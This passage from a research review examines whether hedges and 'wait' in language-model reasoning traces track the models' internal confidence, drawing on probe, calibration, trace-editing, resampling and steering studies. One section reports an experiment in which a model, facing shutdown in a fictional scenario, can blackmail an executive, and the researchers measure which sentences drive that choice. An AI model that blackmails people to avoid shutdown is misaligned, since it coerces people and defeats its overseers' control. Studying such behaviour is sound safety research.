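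Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" when the model is already confident but the text doesn't reveal it. In one example, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, and its reading stayed steady throughout. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

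"Performative" is a strong word for this. The monitor was instructed to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early, so part of the gap reflects its caution. A model that can answer an easy question immediately may also benefit from checking its answer, since 90% confidence leaves room for error. In another of R1's traces, about a Python `print` statement, the probe reached 90% for the output that Python 2 would give, so stopping the model there would have produced the wrong answer. At step 38, the model focused on the fact that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

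On average, though, stopping early reduced accuracy only slightly. Stopping R1 at 95% probe confidence on MMLU-Redux cut tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold cut tokens by half and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on hard questions, much of R1's text comes after the answer is mostly settled.

When the answer settles depends on the task as well as the model. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also finds that a preference for the eventual answer usually forms before the answer appears in the text. In many of its samples, the model was still writing intermediate lines that a template required, which is a more ordinary explanation for the extra text than performative reasoning. By contrast, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that in arithmetic written out step by step,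 stable commitment comes near the end of the trace. It uses a strict definition, counting a forced answer as committed only if it is correct and stays correct at every later point. Models could sometimes give the right answer immediately, but usually didn't keep it throughout the reasoning that followed.

### Counting by response or by sentence

If deliberation continued regardless of the model's confidence, words of reconsideration would be as common in settled traces as in unsettled ones. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label *inflection points*, which are steps where the model corrects itself, has a new insight or questions its earlier reasoning. They called a trace high-confidence if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% at the start and never fell below that. These are the results on MMLU-Redux:

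| Model | High-confidence traces | Inflection points per 100 steps, high-confidence traces | Inflection points per 100 steps, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The table shows a much weaker pattern, with a roughly twofold difference in rate. I calculate from the published rates that about 85% of R1's inflection points fell outside its high-confidence traces, but so did about 72% of its steps.

 

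The traces outside the high-confidence group also need not contain a large shift. For example, a trace in which the probe rose smoothly from 80% to 99% would fall outside the group. The comparison also mixes different questions, so difficulty could explain some of the gap.

Even a twofold difference seems to conflict with Scalena and colleagues' finding that markers such as "wait" are about equally common before and after the commitment boundary. Most of the apparent conflict probably arises because the two results compare different units of text. Suppose a model reconsiders in 2% of its steps on easy questions and 4% on hard ones, both before and after its answer settles. The rate would then differ twofold between whole responses to easy and hard questions, but within the responses to hard questions it would be the same before and after the answer settles.

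Scalena and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, using only traces in which the reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one. This excludes nearly all traces that Boppana and colleagues would call high-confidence, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Boppana and colleagues' own data support this explanation. Using the same models and labels, they tested whether inflection points at individual steps cluster near *probe shifts*, changes of at least 20 percentage points in the top option's probability between consecutive steps. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, but the pattern reversed on GPQA-Diamond. The results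 also changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift. The researchers concluded that there is no consistent local relationship.

The definition of a marker matters too, though probably less. Gemini was instructed to flag only genuine changes of course, which favours events that coincide with a real change in the answer. Scalena and colleagues counted opening words, including routine uses of "let's". Searching a trace for "wait" is closer to their method, so a reader who does this shouldn't expect to find the twofold difference.

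*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* analyzes a different unit, the text right after an answer proposal. Backtracking words follow at least half of its mid-trace proposals. Because the paper excludes hedged guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X", these words come after answers that the model had just stated fairly firmly.

Differences between models are harder to rule out. The two studies have no model in common, though each includes a gpt-oss model of a different size. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer was harder to read early in the trace in the distilled versions of R1 than in the full model, especially at 1.5 billion parameters. Running both kinds of count on the same traces would settle the question.

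### Three estimates of internal confidence

Whether the words match the internal signal also depends on which signal researchers choose. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) treats each paragraph of a trace as a step and compares its wording with three estimates of internal confidence at that step.

They measured the wording by its *decisiveness* $D$, a rating from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the ratings, given eleven examples that included "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" at 0.689 and "The answer is 100" at 1. Its ratings correlated well with human ratings for short statements (0.884) and less well for longer texts (0.629). One example, a pair of plain questions, is rated 0.011, so a step such as "What about the multiples of 15?" might count as extreme doubt even when it only raises a point.

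The three estimates of internal confidence $C$ are:

- *DeepConf* looks at the five most probable next tokens at each position, with probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_5$, and computes $-\frac{1}{5}\sum_j \log P_j$. The value is high when one token has nearly all the probability. The researchers average it over the step, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1.
- *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (RCC) starts from the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, and uses similarities between hidden states to select those linked to the previous step. It then blends the result $q_i$ with the earlier steps, $p_i = 0.4\,q_i + 0.6\,p_{i-1}$. Unlike a probe, it needs no training on labelled examples.
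- *Sampling consistency* has the model continue ten times from the text before the step. The estimate is the share of continuations that a small Qwen model judges consistent with the original step.

The match between wording and confidence at a step is $F = 1 - |D - C|$, so 1 is a perfect match.

One trace shows how far the estimates can diverge. QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier court decision. In its reasoning, it wrote that it was uncertain because it lacked the details of the earlier case, then reconsidered. Its final answer was a definite "No", which was correct. The average decisiveness of the trace was 0.565:

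| Estimate | Internal confidence | Match with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.880 | 0.615 |

The same words look fairly accurate when judged by DeepConf but much too cautious when judged by sampling consistency. The sampling value can be high even when a step expresses doubt, because this method measures whether the model would write much the same step again. If all ten continuations expressed the same uncertainty about the earlier case, the step would get a confidence of 1.

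The DeepConf scale is also somewhat arbitrary. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the formula gives 3.69, and dividing by 8 gives a confidence of only 0.46. The researchers chose 8 after seeing the range of values in early experiments. A different divisor would change every match score and could affect whether the model's wording seems too cautious or too bold. Their finding that internal confidence exceeds decisiveness in 54% of cases with DeepConf and 65% with RCC therefore deserves little weight.

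The match can also be high when the wording never changes, for example if every step had a decisiveness of 0.7 and internal confidence stayed near 0.7. Rank correlations avoid both problems. Across steps, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with sampling consistency. So the wording follows internal confidence to some degree, most clearly for DeepConf, the estimate closest to the choice of words. Some of that correlation may come from the type of text, since a line of algebra is both predictable and free of hedges.

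### Errors that the text doesn't mention

An internal signal can also be strong when the text expresses no doubt. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built arithmetic problems that a model solves over two to four conversation turns. In some versions, they replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, such as one ten times too large or off by one. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the altered conversations from the originals.

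The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 in all five configurations, which used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and included Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on and off. It stayed above 0.91 for types of error left out of its training data, so the probe hadn't just learned to recognize the kinds of mistake it was trained on.

The responses gave almost no hint of these errors. The four configurations without thinking never hedged in 258 responses each, and the thinking configuration hedged in 1% to 2% of its responses. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave one of two values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

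But the probe's score didn't predict whether the error would spoil the final answer. Among the altered conversations, its AUROC for this was between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues treat the gap between detection and prediction as their central result. There are some less interesting reasons for it:

- They trained the probe to detect altered conversations. It gave nearly all of them high scores, which left little variation to separate the harmful errors from the harmless ones. A probe trained on the outcome might do better.
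- The models without thinking solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems. The percentages fit a test set of 86 problems, so an error could have spoiled at most about 27 right answers per model. Five values near 0.5 make a strong relationship unlikely, but a modest one could easily escape notice.
- By the formal definition, an error counts as harmful only if the model solved the unaltered problem. Problems that the model failed either way count as harmless, so most of the comparison group probably had wrong answers too.

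It's also unclear whether hedges are this rare in ordinary reasoning traces. Pandey and colleagues found at least one hedge in about 96% of Qwen3-4B's traces, so a rate of 1% to 2% for the same model family in thinking mode suggests a much narrower list of hedges or an unusual set-up. Thinking also cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the unaltered problems from 29.1% to 12.8%, which is odd for arithmetic.

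Where the error appears may also matter. Kou and colleagues' trained OLMo-3 model usually wrote "wait" soon after a mistake was inserted into the solution it was still writing. Goel and colleagues put their mistakes into an earlier turn, which a model may treat as settled. Also, "wait" isn't a hedge, so a model could respond to an error without expressing the kind of doubt that Goel and colleagues measured.

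### Stated confidence and token probability in 30 models

Asking a model for its confidence doesn't reliably reveal the internal signal. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered questions with fixed options and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The study compared that rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. It did not examine reasoning traces.

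Across individual answers, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.483. Much of that rise comes from mixing instruction-tuned and base models, because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher values on both measures. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation of the averages was −0.005.

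The ratings often cluster near the top of the scale, and a model that nearly always says 8, 9 or 10 can't express many differences. The researchers therefore describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". When the ratings varied more, the two values were more strongly correlated but also further apart, so variety alone doesn't make the ratings accurate.

The ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. Putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence in every case and weakened its link to the token probabilities. The ratings were still useful in a small test that sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-nano and chose among them by vote. Weighting the votes by stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%.

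### When both signals are confident and wrong

Comparing words with internal confidence can't catch an error that affects both. Gani and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 show how serious this can be:

| | Humanity's Last Exam | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.3% | 76.2% |
| Decisiveness | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| RCC | 0.714 | 0.699 |
| DeepConf | 0.726 | 0.674 |
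| Sampling consistency | 0.653 | 0.746 |

The model was wrong on 94% of the exam questions and 24% of the legal ones. Yet its wording was about equally decisive on both, and two of the three internal estimates were slightly higher on the exam. Only sampling consistency was slightly lower on the exam, as it should have been. These are dataset averages, so the signals might still rank answers usefully within each dataset. But a fixed threshold would accept far too many wrong answers on the exam.

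One question from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, illustrates such an error. A character moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where someone else would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and chose the cockpit, where the logbook now was. The right answer was the passenger cabin, where the logbook belonged. QwQ-32B made the same mistake every time, so its sampling consistency was 1.000. The smaller distilled model wrote 147 steps and got the right answer, with a sampling consistency of only 0.535. The wording was almost no help in telling the two traces apart, since decisiveness was 0.667 for the wrong trace and 0.695 for the right one.

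Correctness probes share this weakness to some extent. Of the traces that became unrecoverable partway through, Subhnil and colleagues' probe rated most as probably right. An internal signal may reveal doubt that the words leave out, but only if the model has that doubt.

### Learned style or partial report

There are two ways to read expressions of doubt in a trace. They could be a style that the model learned from its training text and applies by habit. Or they could partly report an internal state, in the sense that the model writes more of them when its internal confidence is lower. The two readings predict different things:

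| Comparison | If doubt is only style | If doubt partly reports an internal state |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model, trained on different traces | Wording can change while internal confidence stays the same | Wording and internal confidence tend to change together |
| Several attempts at one question | Doubt is unrelated to internal confidence | Less confident attempts contain more doubt |
| Different points in one trace | Markers are unrelated to shifts in confidence | Markers cluster around shifts |
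| A researcher raises internal confidence | Doubt stays the same | Doubt becomes rarer |

Gani and colleagues provide good evidence for style. They compared two ordinary chat models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces:

| Model and test | Decisiveness, before and after | RCC | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 |
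| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 |

The wording became far more hesitant in all four cases. For Llama, internal confidence stayed level or rose, as we would expect if the hesitation were a matter of style. For Qwen, DeepConf fell on both tests, though much less than decisiveness did. The researchers say the added hesitation doesn't correspond to lower internal confidence, but for Qwen that is true only of RCC.

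Instructions had less effect than training. When the researchers asked reasoning models to express their confidence truthfully in the trace, the match between the models' stated and internal confidence hardly changed on average. The models may express confidence out of a habit that is hard to override, but they may also have poor access to their own confidence.

The best evidence for a partial report is the twofold difference in inflection points, together with Kou and colleagues' finding that "wait" is much more common after an inserted error than after a correct step. A fixed habit of writing "wait" at regular intervals couldn't produce the second result. The evidence from different points in one trace is mixed. Neither Boppana and colleagues nor Gani and colleagues report whether less confident attempts at the same question contain more doubt.

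The two readings are compatible, and Boppana and colleagues' rates suggest how both could be true. In both models, inflection points were about twice as common outside the high-confidence traces. But gpt-oss-120b had more inflection points per 100 steps in its high-confidence traces (5.3) than R1 had in its other traces (4.5). Part of this gap may come from how the models divide their text into paragraphs. Still, the simplest explanation is that training sets each model's usual rate of reconsideration, and internal confidence raises or lowers it.

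If so, the same amount of doubt means different things in different models. A trace with five reconsiderations in 100 steps would be slightly confident for gpt-oss-120b but unusually doubtful for R1. A reader would have to know a model's usual rate of reconsideration before concluding anything from its words, and even then could expect only a modest change in the odds that the answer is correct.

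## Adding, removing and reading doubt at chosen points in the text

If a model expresses more doubt on the questions it gets wrong, the doubt may be contributing to the errors, or the difficulty of the questions may be causing both. Counting expressions of doubt can't distinguish these possibilities, but researchers can change the doubt in a trace while keeping the question the same, and see whether the model's stated confidence or answer changes.

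### Taking the doubt out of a finished trace

Yoon and colleagues first compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Over six datasets, the elicited confidence of the reasoning models was better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Differences in accuracy don't explain this. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B were right about equally often (73% and 72%), but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129. The count of 33 is a little uncertain because the paper's tables give identical figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six datasets, and one set is presumably a copying mistake.

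The researchers edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to find out which part mattered, then had the model answer and rate its confidence again. In one version, they cut the passage where the model reasons about its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed or reworded hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 cut the alternatives and backtracking and kept only what directly supported the final answer.

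| Trace the model saw | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

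On trivia questions, none of the edits changed accuracy by more than one percentage point, but the doubt in the trace did affect the model's stated confidence.

Removing the hedges made calibration worse but improved the ranking of answers. On TriviaQA, the model now gave almost only two ratings, 95% and 65%. An invented example with 100 answers, 70 of them right, shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions:

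| Trace | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hedges | 85% | 40 | 34 (85%) |
| With hedges | 60% | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Without hedges | 95% | 75 | 63 (84%) |
| Without hedges | 65% | 25 | 7 (28%) |

With hedges, the ratings match the accuracy exactly, so the ECE is 0, but the AUROC is only 0.64. Without hedges, both ratings are too high and the ECE rises to 0.175. But the AUROC also rises, to 0.75, because the higher rating now goes to 90% of the right answers and only 40% of the wrong ones.

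Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model's use of only two ratings. That can't be the full explanation, because merging the levels of a well-ordered score creates ties, which normally lower the AUROC. The model's ratings must have separated right answers from wrong ones better once the hedges were removed. Perhaps habitual hedges had lowered its ratings for right and wrong answers alike. GPT-4.1 could also probably answer many of the questions itself, and its rewording may have included clues to the correct answers.

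Cutting the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most and also worsened the ranking. On TriviaQA, ECE was slightly worse than with no trace. But this edit changes several things at once. It presumably removed many hedges along with the rejected alternatives, and it left the model with a one-sided case for its answer, so it's not surprising that the model's confidence became less accurate.

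Adding doubt was less effective than removing it. Appending "Wait," to finished traces and letting the models continue didn't reliably improve calibration. Showing chat models three examples of long, exploratory reasoning did help, lowering GLM-4's expected calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029. The text a model writes after "wait" may well matter more for calibration than the word itself.

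### Asking for confidence before and after a "wait"

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single moment of doubt in a trace lowers the model's confidence, a question that deleting every hedge doesn't answer. They used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, and VL-Calibration, a version of it trained to state its confidence accurately.

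A program searched the models' traces for markers such as "wait", "actually" and "let me recheck". These are mostly backtracking words rather than hedges. It found at least one in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's traces and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. For each marker, the researchers cut the trace twice, once just before the marker and once at the end of the sentence that followed it. They put the model's original final answer after both cuts and asked for a rating from 0 to 10. To detect small changes, they used the probability $P(c)$ of each possible rating $c$ to compute an average:

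$$\bar{c} = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\,P(c)$$

If doubt lowers confidence, $\bar{c}$ should drop from the first cut to the second. It changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration, and neither model showed a systematic decrease.

The missing decrease is weaker evidence than it seems, because confidence shouldn't always fall. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the final answer is 47, but the text before "Wait, 15 is on both lists" supports 53. Confidence in 47 should therefore be low before that sentence and higher after it. In a trace where the model's confidence in its final answer is already high, a "wait" that raises a real problem should lower it. Averaging the two kinds of case can give a change close to zero even if the model responds sensibly to each one, so testing them separately would be much better. The high share of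 cases with almost no change is stronger evidence, at least for Qwen3-VL.

Yang and colleagues consider this part of a wider problem that they call *trajectory-independence*, meaning that stated confidence hardly depends on what the trace contains. To measure it, they replaced one part of a trace (the description of the image, the reasoning or the answer) and compared the distributions of ratings, $P$ and $Q$, that two alternative versions produced:

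$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table gives the share of comparisons in which it was at most 0.1, for the models with 4 billion parameters:

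| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The last row is the most worrying, since different answers to one question usually aren't equally likely to be right. The other rows are harder to interpret because the researchers asked for a different description that was still consistent with the image, or a different route to the same answer. If the replacement is as good as the original, the rating should stay the same.

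In a second test, the researchers replaced a description, a line of reasoning or an answer with a version containing one deliberate error. The average rating fell by only 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the errors were subtle, however, and a judge model identified the faulty version in only 72% to 76% of pairs.

Finally, they hid the entire trace while the model rated its answer. Qwen3-VL's average rating fell slightly and VL-Calibration's rose slightly, yet VL-Calibration's ratings predicted correctness far better, with an average AUROC of 0.764 against 0.537 for Qwen3-VL at the smaller size. A model can evidently learn to give useful ratings from the question, the image and the answer while relying little on its own reasoning, so its ratings could be informative even if words like "wait" in the trace had no effect on them.

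Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't apply to every model. Their larger, text-only model changed its ratings considerably when they edited its traces.

### Writing low confidence into a solution

Doubt could also change what the model does next. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested this with four chat models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step alone and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct.

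Theron collected 15,200 attempts and focused on problems that a model solved only some of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, which could not see the percentages, located the first wrong step in 2,017 of the solutions. In a blind check of 30 solutions, it chose the same step as Theron in 28.

The percentages barely changed at the errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the work so far ranged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5 to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama's errors, compared with 4.1% of correct steps at the same position. In the other three models, it dropped that much at no more than 1.6% of errors. When Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution, the percentages separated correct from faulty work with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

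He then cut solutions immediately after the first wrong step and had the models continue. The cut text ended in one of five ways: with the model's own percentages, with both set to 95%, 50% or 10%, or with the model's own percentages followed by a sentence that began "Wait" and named the faulty step. Together with a similar test on correct solutions, this produced 27,568 continuations. The table shows how often they reached the right answer after an error:

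| Ending of the cut text | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own percentages | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| "Wait", naming the faulty step | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |

All four models did better after a stated confidence of 10% than after one of 95%. So they act on low confidence once it is in the text, but rarely write it themselves when they make an error. In every model except Mistral, the improvement was larger when the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work whenever its confidence in everything so far was below 50%, though part of that gain comes from the model following the instruction. With that instruction, Phi-4 recovered in 38.5% of continuations after a stated confidence of 10%.

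Doubt did harm when it followed a correct step. Compared with 95%, a rating of 10% lowered the share of right answers from 92.6% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5, 81.8% to 68.8% for Llama, 69.7% to 62.1% for Mistral and 93.8% to 75.7% for Phi-4. Whether inserting doubt helps overall therefore depends on how often it lands on a real error. If a share $\pi$ of the insertions follow errors, each of those raises the chance of a right answer by $g$, and each of the others lowers it by $l$, the net effect is

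$$\pi g - (1 - \pi)\,l, \quad \text{which is positive when } \pi > \frac{l}{g + l}.$$

For Llama, $g$ is 10.2 points and $l$ is 13.0, so at least 56% of the insertions must follow a real error. The minimum is 36% for Qwen2.5, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

A reasoning model's "wait" would fall well short of these thresholds. In the earlier calculation, which assumed an error in one step out of 20, only about 13% of the trained OLMo-3 model's "waits" followed an error. But reasoning models usually return to the same answer after reconsidering, so a needless "wait" probably harms them much less than a rating of 10% harms a chat model.

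Theron's models also wrote percentages on request, which may be a poor way to detect errors. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, OLMo-3 usually wrote "wait" soon after an inserted error. This spontaneous word may reflect mistakes that a requested percentage does not. But the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure, since Kou and colleagues used a reasoning model and inserted errors, while Theron used chat models and their own errors.

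### Resampling a sentence of doubt

Another way to test whether a sentence matters is to go back to the point just before it and let the model write something else. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for every sentence in 20 traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The traces were one right and one wrong attempt at each of ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time.

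For a sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. In the second group, the model wrote some other sentence $T_i$ in its place. They discarded the continuations in which $T_i$ meant much the same as $S_i$, and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A)\,\bigr]$$

$A$ is the final answer when the model keeps the sentence, and $A'$ is the answer when it writes something different. The symbol $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". If 60 of 100 answers are right with the sentence and 40 of 100 without it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the importance is about 0.08. If the sentence makes no difference, the importance is 0.

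GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Sentences expressing confusion, re-evaluating or backtracking were labeled "uncertainty management" and made up 14% of the total. These sentences and planning sentences changed the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. A smaller model distilled into Llama showed the same pattern.

With forced answering, calculations mattered most instead. This makes sense because forced answering measures only what the model can answer at that moment, and a decision to try another approach may not help until many sentences later. In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed that the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply at that sentence, but forced answering did not detect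 the rise.

The results of Bogdan and colleagues are not enough to conclude that expressions of doubt improve answers. The importance score has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish sentences that ruin a good attempt from sentences that rescue a bad one. The labelling instructions also counted proposals of alternative plans as uncertainty management, and the new plan may matter more than the doubt. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so their results provide little evidence about the many late "waits" that lead back to an answer the model has already reached.

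Doubt affects how much the model checks. In a trace about counting digits in page numbers, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points, but the final answer was still wrong.

### Why a deleted doubt comes back

The same trace shows why deleting a doubt may achieve little. Just before the doubt, the model had calculated a difference of 89, which raised the probability of the doubt by 24 points. If a researcher deletes the doubt, the surprising number is still there, and the model can react to it a sentence later. Bogdan and colleagues also found that when the model replaced an uncertainty sentence, it usually wrote another one.

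A single deletion can therefore make a doubt look unimportant even if its content matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this problem by deleting repeatedly. After replacing a sentence, they search the rest of the trace for one with a similar meaning. If they find one, they resample from there, and continue until the content no longer appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's *resilience*. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the content never came back.

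They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model reads company emails, learns that it will be shut down, and can blackmail an executive. With the ordinary measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When the researchers kept removed content from returning, plans appeared more important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision and disappeared after about one to four rounds. They did not measure how many rounds it takes to get rid of an expression of doubt, such as a typical "I'm not sure".

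### Doubt the model would not have written

Most of these experiments show the model text that it would rarely or never produce. Phi-4's average confidence at its errors was 99.9%, so even 95% is unusual for it. Setting its percentages to 95% raised the share of continuations that reconsidered earlier work from 0.5% to 20.5%, presumably because the number looked odd. The solutions recovered no more often after 95% than after Phi-4's own percentages, so the oddity doesn't explain the whole effect of a 10% rating. But it does make the reaction to an inserted number a poor guide to what the model would do if it became unsure by itself.

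Macar and colleagues tested how much a sentence's origin matters by inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail, including expressions of doubt such as "But I'm not sure." Some were handwritten or came from other traces. The researchers selected others with the intended meaning from candidates the model generated at the insertion point.

Inserting handwritten or borrowed sentences usually changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences that the model generated in place had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of those it had generated itself. So even if a handwritten "I'm not sure" has no effect, doubt that the model generates itself may have one.

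Some of this advantage could come from location. The model's own doubt is available only at points where the model sometimes expresses it, and the decision may be easier to change there. The immediate reactions also differed less than the final decisions. The model changed its plan after 67.4% of its own sentences and 64.7% of the handwritten ones.

The same limitation applies to deleting hedges and to replacing a proposed answer with a more confident or more hedged sentence. A trace that GPT-4.1 has stripped of hedges is not the trace that R1-Distill-Qwen would have written if it had been sure, so R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence after reading the edited trace may differ from its confidence after writing a sure one itself.

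Researchers can avoid the problem by changing the question and letting the model write the entire trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong option, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model then wrote "wait" 30% less often than it did without the hint. A trace may therefore contain fewer signs of doubt because something in the prompt is pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

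## Steering hidden confidence and retraining the stated report

Researchers can also change a model's hidden states and let it generate its own text, which avoids inserting sentences the model would not have written. But the altered hidden states may be just as unnatural.

Researchers usually find a steering direction by taking a *difference in means*, as Scherbakov and colleagues did to build their vectors from stories. Here, the direction is the average hidden state at a chosen token over high-confidence examples minus the average over low-confidence ones, $d = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}$.

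Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the two groups' averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then $d$ would be (2, 0), and adding it to a hidden state would change only the first number. $d$ captures every average difference between the groups, not just confidence. If high-confidence examples tend to come later in the trace, $d$ will partly encode position.

### Confidence and commitment at an answer proposal

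Cheng and colleagues used this method in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* to study why a model stops at one answer proposal and reconsiders at another. They tested OLMo-3-32B-Think, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on three mathematics benchmarks and two multiple-choice benchmarks. The models proposed an answer 6 to 10 times per trace on average, but between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer.

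After each proposal, the researchers added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. The *confidence direction* is the difference in means between proposals with high and low ratings, measured at the last token of the added text. The *commitment direction* is the difference between final proposals and earlier ones, measured at the last token of the proposal itself.

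They then added each direction to the hidden state at a single token. They scaled it so that a strength of $\alpha = 1$ adds a vector as long as the average hidden state at that layer, which is a very large change. The table gives the effects of $\alpha = -1$ and $\alpha = +1$ on the chance that a backtracking word comes next (in percentage points) and on the rating from 0 to 9:

| Model | Direction | Backtracking, −1 / +1 | Stated confidence, −1 / +1 |
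|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| OLMo-3 | Commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill | Confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill | Commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

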